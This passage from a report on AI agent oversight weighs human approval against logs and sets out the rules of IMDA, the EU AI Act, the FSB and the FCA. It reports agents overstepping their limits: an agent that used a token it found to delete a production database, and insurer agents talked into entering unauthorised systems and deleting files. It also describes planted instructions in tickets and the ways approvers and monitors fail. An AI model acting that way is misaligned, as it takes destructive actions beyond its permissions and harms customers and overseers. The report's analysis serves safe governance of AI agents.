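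People may agree more easily on what an action does than on whether it is too risky to run without review. Three people who labelled Yan's tools by type of action scored 0.88 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a score of 0.52, on a similar scale, for three reviewers who judged whether coding actions were safe. Those reviewers were language models playing people with different attitudes to risk, so agreement among real colleagues might be higher or lower.

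The best reply is that rules can include the facts of the case as well as the name of the action. For example, a rule can require approval for any deletion in production without a backup from the past day, and software can check that condition before the agent acts. The company can also require approval for anything the rules don't recognise, though this means more requests. This approach works for a maintenance agent with a few known database operations, but much less well for an agent with a shell, where the company has to rely more on a sandbox and narrow permissions. Whether dangerous actions are recognisable, as the argument assumes, therefore depends partly on the company, which can make them easier to recognise by giving its agents simpler tools.

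### Ruinous losses and harm to other people

The average loss can be small even when a single loss would end the company. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $5 million, more than the company could survive, but happens only once in a million deletions. An approver who catches half of the wrong deletions saves an average of $2.50 per request, so the formula favors a log. But at 12 deletions a day, the chance of at least one such loss over ten years is about 4%.

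Darapaneni and colleagues propose a spending limit based on a 2002 result by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. In this example the expected loss is $5 per deletion, so the limit is about $1.85 and a $5 review is far above it. But the limit is also based on average losses, so the owners might still sensibly pay $60 a day for approvals, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

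Even then, an approver who catches half of the wrong deletions leaves about a 2% chance of ruin over the ten years. A separate backup that the agent can't delete would probably reduce the danger more. For losses that a company could not survive, it is better to take away the agent's permission or protect a copy of the data, and to use approval as an additional check.

A company may also ignore harm to others. The people who couldn't collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion were customers of the rental businesses, not of PocketOS. Suppose a leak of customer records does $500,000 of harm, but the company that runs the agent bears only $50,000 of it. Approval then saves the company $2.50 per query, but it saves $25 when harm to others is counted. A company that considers only its own costs will choose the log.

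When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company's own calculation is a poor guide to how much oversight it should have. The argument for proportional oversight doesn't justify leaving out that harm, so the fault is in the company's incentives. Liability can correct them by making the company pay for the harm, although Darapaneni and colleagues point out that this requires a record that traces the harm to its cause. Regulators can also require oversight directly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, but doesn't clearly oblige the organisations that use those systems to implement the oversight measures.

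### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

If an agent's record shows that it rarely makes harmful requests, requiring approval prevents less harm, and the approver's time is better spent elsewhere. Many users already relax their oversight on this basis. Anthropic found that by their 750th session, Claude Code users let everything run without approval more than 40% of the time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they reduce their oversight after an agent has performed reliably.

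The record the company needs before it stops requiring approval depends on the action's break-even point. If an agent has done no harm in n attempts, its true rate of harm is probably below 3 in n, at 95% confidence. Requiring approval for a permanent deletion is worthwhile unless harm is rarer than 1 in 50,000, so the company would need 150,000 harmless deletions before dropping the requirement. At 12 a day, that would take 34 years. With the undo window, the break-even point is 1 in 500, so 1,500 harmless deletions would be enough, and those would take about four months. The company can therefore reduce approvals much sooner by adding an undo window than by waiting for permanent deletions to prove safe.

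A tired approver may have allowed several bad deletions, so the company has to check each deletion's effects before adding it to the record, and count harmless outcomes rather than approvals.

The record also stops being a good guide when the model, its tools or its tasks change. Tasks can change without anyone noticing, as in the September 2026 case, where ten safe corrections preceded a bulk deletion. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. People therefore seem to check less often on complex tasks, where an agent's record on easy tasks is the weakest evidence. Anthropic's suggested explanations are that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

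A company should therefore relax approval only for the model, tools and type of task that the record covers, and restore it when any of them changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills to oversee the rest.

If upgrades are frequent, a new model may arrive before the old one has completed its four months. The company can shorten the wait by testing the new model on a copy of the database, where it can attempt 1,500 deletions without risk to customers. The tests need to resemble the real work, including vague requests such as "remove obsolete tables". Otherwise, the company will learn only that the agent can delete a table when told which one to delete.

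## How regulators and companies set the levels

Companies can model their approval rules on what regulators have published, though most of it is advice. Regulators broadly agree that oversight should increase with risk, but they differ on which actions should wait for a person's approval, who is responsible for the result, and whether anyone has to show that approval works.

### When Singapore recommends approval

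Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI has some of the most detailed advice. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. It suggests human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in medicine or law, or anything that may create liability
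- irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual ones, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- any others that the user picks, such as purchases above a certain amount

The entry on unusual behavior covers cases that a rule about reads and writes would miss. An agent that opens a database unrelated to its work would have to ask, even if it is only reading. At PocketOS, a similar rule for files could have stopped the agent when it opened the one containing the token, before it sent any request to Railway. But software can recognise unusual behavior only if it has a record of usual behavior. A delivery company can calculate a median from thousands of past routes, but a new agent has no history, and an agent that repairs unexpected faults may do something unusual every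 week.

Requiring approval for every irreversible action, as a literal reading of IMDA's list suggests, would overwhelm some approvers. An AI support agent that answers 500 customers a day would need 500 approvals, because its messages can't be recalled. IMDA considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale and offers the listed actions only as examples, so each company has to narrow the list. A company might let the agent send standard replies without approval but require it for messages that promise money or go to more than 50 people.

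The framework also covers the form of the request, which should be short and make the risk clear. A choice to allow or refuse is enough for database access, but a person should be able to edit a plan. For high-risk actions, a company can ask for a written reason before the person approves or refuses. This makes refusing as much work as approving, so a company that wants its approvers to lean towards caution could ask for a reason only when they approve.

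The agent should not act if the approval system fails, either because nobody can reach the supervisor or because the agent tries a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. The second case matters because a gap in the rules then leads to a refusal. At PocketOS, where no safety rule mentioned storage volumes, refusal by default would have blocked the deletion, but only if the software enforcing it had stood between the agent and Railway.

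The 2026 Singapore Consensus leaves the thresholds for human intervention to deployers. It lists risk, reversibility and complexity as criteria. Complexity is an awkward one because a complex action needs more oversight but is also harder for an approver to judge. If a person can't tell what a 300-line script will delete, requiring their approval doesn't make them better able to catch a mistake. It would help more to have the agent split the work into simpler steps.

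### Company schemes with more than two levels

Dayos, the Singapore automation company whose risk scores came up earlier, built an agent that receives all its internal IT requests. The scores put each type of request into one of three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a fix, the employee who asked for it confirms, and a reviewer later audits a selection |
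| 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | People do the work without the agent |

A rule that only chooses between a log and an approval doesn't cover the last tier, where the agent may not act even with permission. The lowest tier also requires more than a log, because the employee has to confirm the fix. That catches misunderstandings, such as resetting the wrong account, but it doesn't check whether the employee should have what they asked for. Someone who requests access to the payroll folder, for example, will confirm the request even if they shouldn't have access.

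The audit is the only check on that question. It happens every two weeks and covers only some tickets, so it can easily miss a single mistake.

The tiers also depend on sorting requests correctly. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, although giving someone access usually means changing a permission. A ticket's wording could therefore determine whether the agent grants the access alone or may not touch the request. According to IMDA, the agent itself reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. This gives the agent some control over its own level of oversight, which someone could exploit by planting text in a ticket. Fixed rules for the highest tier, enforced by denying the agent the permissions it would need to act, would remove the problem.

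Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs. Its case study is a good example of how to grade requests, but it gives no error rates, so it isn't evidence that the grades are right.

Tencent's CodeBuddy grades operations instead of requests. It reads files without asking, but asks before it edits them, runs a shell command or fetches a web page, which can leak data or bring in planted instructions. For outside tools, it follows allow, ask or deny rules, and a newly connected tool server must also pass a trust check before its first use.

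Users and organisations can give CodeBuddy approvals that last beyond a single action, and can also set its default level of oversight for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site and stricter ones for a project with access to secrets or production systems. In Singapore's general advice, users add approval requirements to those of their organisation. CodeBuddy's users can also relax the defaults, which reduces prompts when they know what the project can access. But an engineer at PocketOS might reasonably have chosen loose settings for a staging task without knowing that a file on the machine held a token for production.

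To help users judge complex commands, CodeBuddy explains them in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a command that copies a database into a compressed backup file with today's date in its name. CodeBuddy tells the user that the original database won't change and calls the command "a read-only operation". The command does only read the database, but it also writes to the backup folder. If a backup with the same name already existed, the command would normally overwrite it. If the copying then failed, an empty or incomplete file would replace a good backup. The explanation is useful, but a user who relied on it alone would miss this risk.

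Two other companies in the framework use controls other than logs and approvals of single actions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total payout at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. If base salaries came to $400,000 and the margin were 5%, a faulty run could pay out at most $420,000, although it might still divide the money wrongly. The director makes one decision a month, and the cap on losses holds even if the director doesn't monitor the run.

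Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, has employees vet each outside message before its agent receives it. The agent, the company's first for outsiders, answers questions about the company. Employees can remove planted instructions before the agent reads them, which reduces the likelihood of a bad action but not its impact. The check requires a person for every message, and the company expects to drop it as the agent becomes more reliable.

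### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes proportional oversight a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, meaning the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

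Article 14 has no general list of actions that need approval. Its only explicit approval requirement is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine categories and matched their actions to the laws they trigger. Agents that screen and rank job applicants are high-risk, as are finance agents that assess people's creditworthiness. A customer service agent can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. Coding and operations agents run commands and deploy software, but Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties and product security rules for them, with no high-risk trigger.

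The maintenance agent that can erase a production database would therefore usually fall outside Article 14, while an agent that only ranks job applicants falls within it. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which are more at stake for rejected applicants than for a company that loses a table. An agent that serves as a safety component in a power network or other critical infrastructure would also be high-risk. But the Act's risk levels depend more on the field an agent works in than on what it is authorised to do, so a company can't use them to decide which database operations need approval. Agents outside the high-risk group can also harm customers, as happened with the PocketOS deletion.

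The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk rules to the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would delay the rules for those uses until supporting standards are ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should check its deadline in the current consolidated text, because the 2024 version may be out of date.

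The Act doesn't state when reviewing an action afterwards is too late. Nannini and colleagues conclude from its fixed requirements that any technical standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight that opens when a system carries out many steps by itself. By the same reasoning, log review alone would hardly satisfy Article 14 for a high-risk agent that takes irreversible actions, because a person who reads the log the next morning can't stop or reverse them.

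Suppose a recruitment agent ranks 200 applicants overnight. If nobody has acted on the ranking, a recruiter can correct any mistake in the morning, so review afterwards may be enough. If the agent has also sent 150 rejections and filled the interview slots, a correction may come too late for applicants who have accepted other jobs. The provider would need to hold the rejections for approval, delay them long enough for someone to cancel them, or not let the agent send them. Recruitment agents also come under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing.

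The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a short time for agents. Anthropic found the fourth of the incidents described earlier about seven months after it was logged, by which time a company that kept its logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the record.

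Companies have had little official help in applying these rules to agents. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act does not define "agent", and that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the technical standards would probably not fully address agents' risks. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is also good advice for agents outside the high-risk group, as long as the inventory covers the credentials an agent can find as well as the tools its developers gave it.

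### Approval and limits in finance

Financial regulators have gone further in naming the actions that should wait for a person. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued final guidance on AI in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, which include human oversight proportionate to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each application. In one case in the guidance, a large life insurer tested its agents and found they could be talked into trying to enter systems they weren't authorized to use, and one tried to delete data files.

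The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists specific controls for agents. Firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside its original scope. The draft suggests that one or two people approve financial transactions above a certain value, especially those that use customers' money. It also suggests keeping agents from accessing payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

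The draft lets each firm set its own threshold. If the threshold applies only to single payments, an agent with a $10,000 limit could pay a $45,000 invoice in five parts of $9,000 without asking anyone. This could happen even if nobody meant to evade the rule, for example because the supplier asked for instalments. Applying the threshold to the total paid to one recipient over a month would close most of this gap.

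Under the draft, firms also define triggers that move an agent from one form of oversight to another, based on its measured performance or a user's request. For example, an agent whose accuracy dropped below a set level could go back from occasional checks to needing approval for every decision. The triggers are a useful addition to the rule that an agent earns more freedom through a good record, because firms decide in advance when the agent loses that freedom.

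The final version is stricter. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk cases more closely. The FSB's reasons for the change included feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in agents. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval because a manager who has approved an employee's first 20 payments can infer something about that person's judgement, but an agent that handled 20 payments well may misread the next one in a way no employee would.

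In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They cover technology companies and social media platforms as well as firms the FCA already regulates. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions rather than only give information. A company whose product gains these abilities may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. This applies proportional oversight to the company instead of the action, since the legal duties grow when the agent gains authority.

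Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate FCA guidance for consumers, under which they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set beforehand. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the regulator, in its examples of good and poor practice, said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Like Terminal 3's payroll credential, a preset limit still works when nobody is paying attention. As with the FSB's payment thresholds, the limit should cover total spending as well as each purchase.

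Banks also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and whether to accept payments it instructs at all. The same problem arises when a database can check an agent's credential but not the task the agent was given. If a customer requires approval for every payment over £100, the bank can't refuse a payment for breaking that rule unless it knows about the rule.

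### Whether accountability can replace approval

Some senior officials doubt that human approval deserves so much weight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important.

The FSB's draft, published three weeks later, allows both. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at scale shaped the draft's advice on oversight. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the draft describes a "human-in-command" approach, in which people decide how much autonomy to allow, set the guardrails and manage the overall impact. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

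The evidence on human approvers supports doubts about mandatory approval. If approvers in a stream of routine prompts miss most of the dangerous commands, a rule that requires approval may mainly produce a record that somebody clicked "yes". A firm held responsible for the outcome can choose whichever safeguard works best, such as an undo window, narrower permissions or an automated reviewer, and has a reason to find out which one does.

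But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm. A manager who accepts full responsibility for a deleted database can't restore it by doing so. The threat of a penalty changes a firm's behavior only if the firm expects somebody to trace the harm back to it, which was far from certain in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases. And if a loss bankrupts the firm, nobody is left to pay the full cost. Accountability therefore gives firms a reason to choose good controls, but they still need a control in place before an irreversible action. The FSB's final guidance is consistent with this, since it strengthened the advice on approval.

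IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for the agent's actions. It suggests that, within the organisation, leaders set the permitted uses and limits on data, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams define baseline protections, and users follow the policies and report faults. PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for an agent that drafts internal reports. The owner of each use case is responsible for human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor the agent, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

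A division like this can still leave the blame with the wrong person. An approver who sees only a raw command can't be expected to spot a fault hidden in a script, and usually has no power to change the display, reduce the number of requests or add an undo window. Holding the approver responsible for the deletion would punish inattention without fixing what caused it. The FCA puts responsibility on the regulated firm and its senior managers, who have that power. This seems better, although an approver who ignores a clear warning should still answer for it.

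Vendors further complicate accountability. The PocketOS deletion involved products from three other companies, but under Singapore's framework PocketOS would still be accountable because it deployed the agent. The framework advises companies to settle security and performance obligations in contracts beforehand and, where a contract leaves gaps, to reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk. The FCA likewise holds firms responsible whether they built the system or bought it. The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act clearly obliges deployers to carry out the oversight measures themselves.

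### Who has to show that approval works

The main positions compare as follows:

| | What triggers approval | Who is responsible | Whether anyone must show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user adds | The deploying organisation and its overseers | Recommends regular audits of approvers |
| Singapore Consensus | Risk, reversibility and complexity guide the level of intervention | Deployers choose the level | Sets research priorities, not duties |
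| EU AI Act | No general trigger, but oversight must fit risk, autonomy and context | Providers design the oversight and deployers assign the people | Providers of high-risk systems must document their oversight measures |
| FSB | High-risk actions, steps outside the agent's scope and large transactions | The firm and named staff | Recommends checking whether oversight is effective |
| FCA | The consumer's choice of approval or preset limits | The firm and its senior managers | Expects firms to show that they understand risks and controls |

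Singapore's audits rely on how often approvers refuse or change requests and how quickly they respond. Both measures are hard to interpret, as explained earlier. The framework also suggests using data analysis to find approvers whose decisions differ from the norm, but this could pick out the wrong person. If nine of ten approvers allow 99% of requests without reading them, and the tenth reads every request and allows 90%, the analysis flags the tenth.

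The FSB draft would have firms investigate reviewers who always approve what the agent recommends, and those who override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. For objectivity, staff who did not design the agent would monitor it after deployment. The draft would also reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which requires a firm to know which decisions were right. After a payment is refused, for example, someone has to find out whether it was really wrong.

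The companies' own schemes are weaker on this point. Dayos audits the tickets its agent closes alone, but its case study describes no similar check on the engineers who approve the harder ones. These engineers also work from the agent's diagnosis, so they could approve a convincing mistake. CodeBuddy's case study describes explanations and a monitor for suspicious commands, but no measure of how often users catch a bad command.

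European law uses the word "effectively" without setting a numerical standard for it. A provider must document its assessment of the oversight measures its system needs, but for most of the listed uses it checks its own compliance. It could therefore describe a well-designed approval screen without testing whether the people using the screen notice a harmful request.

The FCA comes closest to putting the burden of proof on firms. According to Albu, firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates, and what controls those risks need "in real time and in stress situations". That falls short of proving that the controls work, but a supervisor could reasonably ask a bank that relies on approval how many harmful requests its approvers catch on a busy afternoon. The bank could measure this with planted requests like those in Anthropic's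 experiment, but not with its approval rate.
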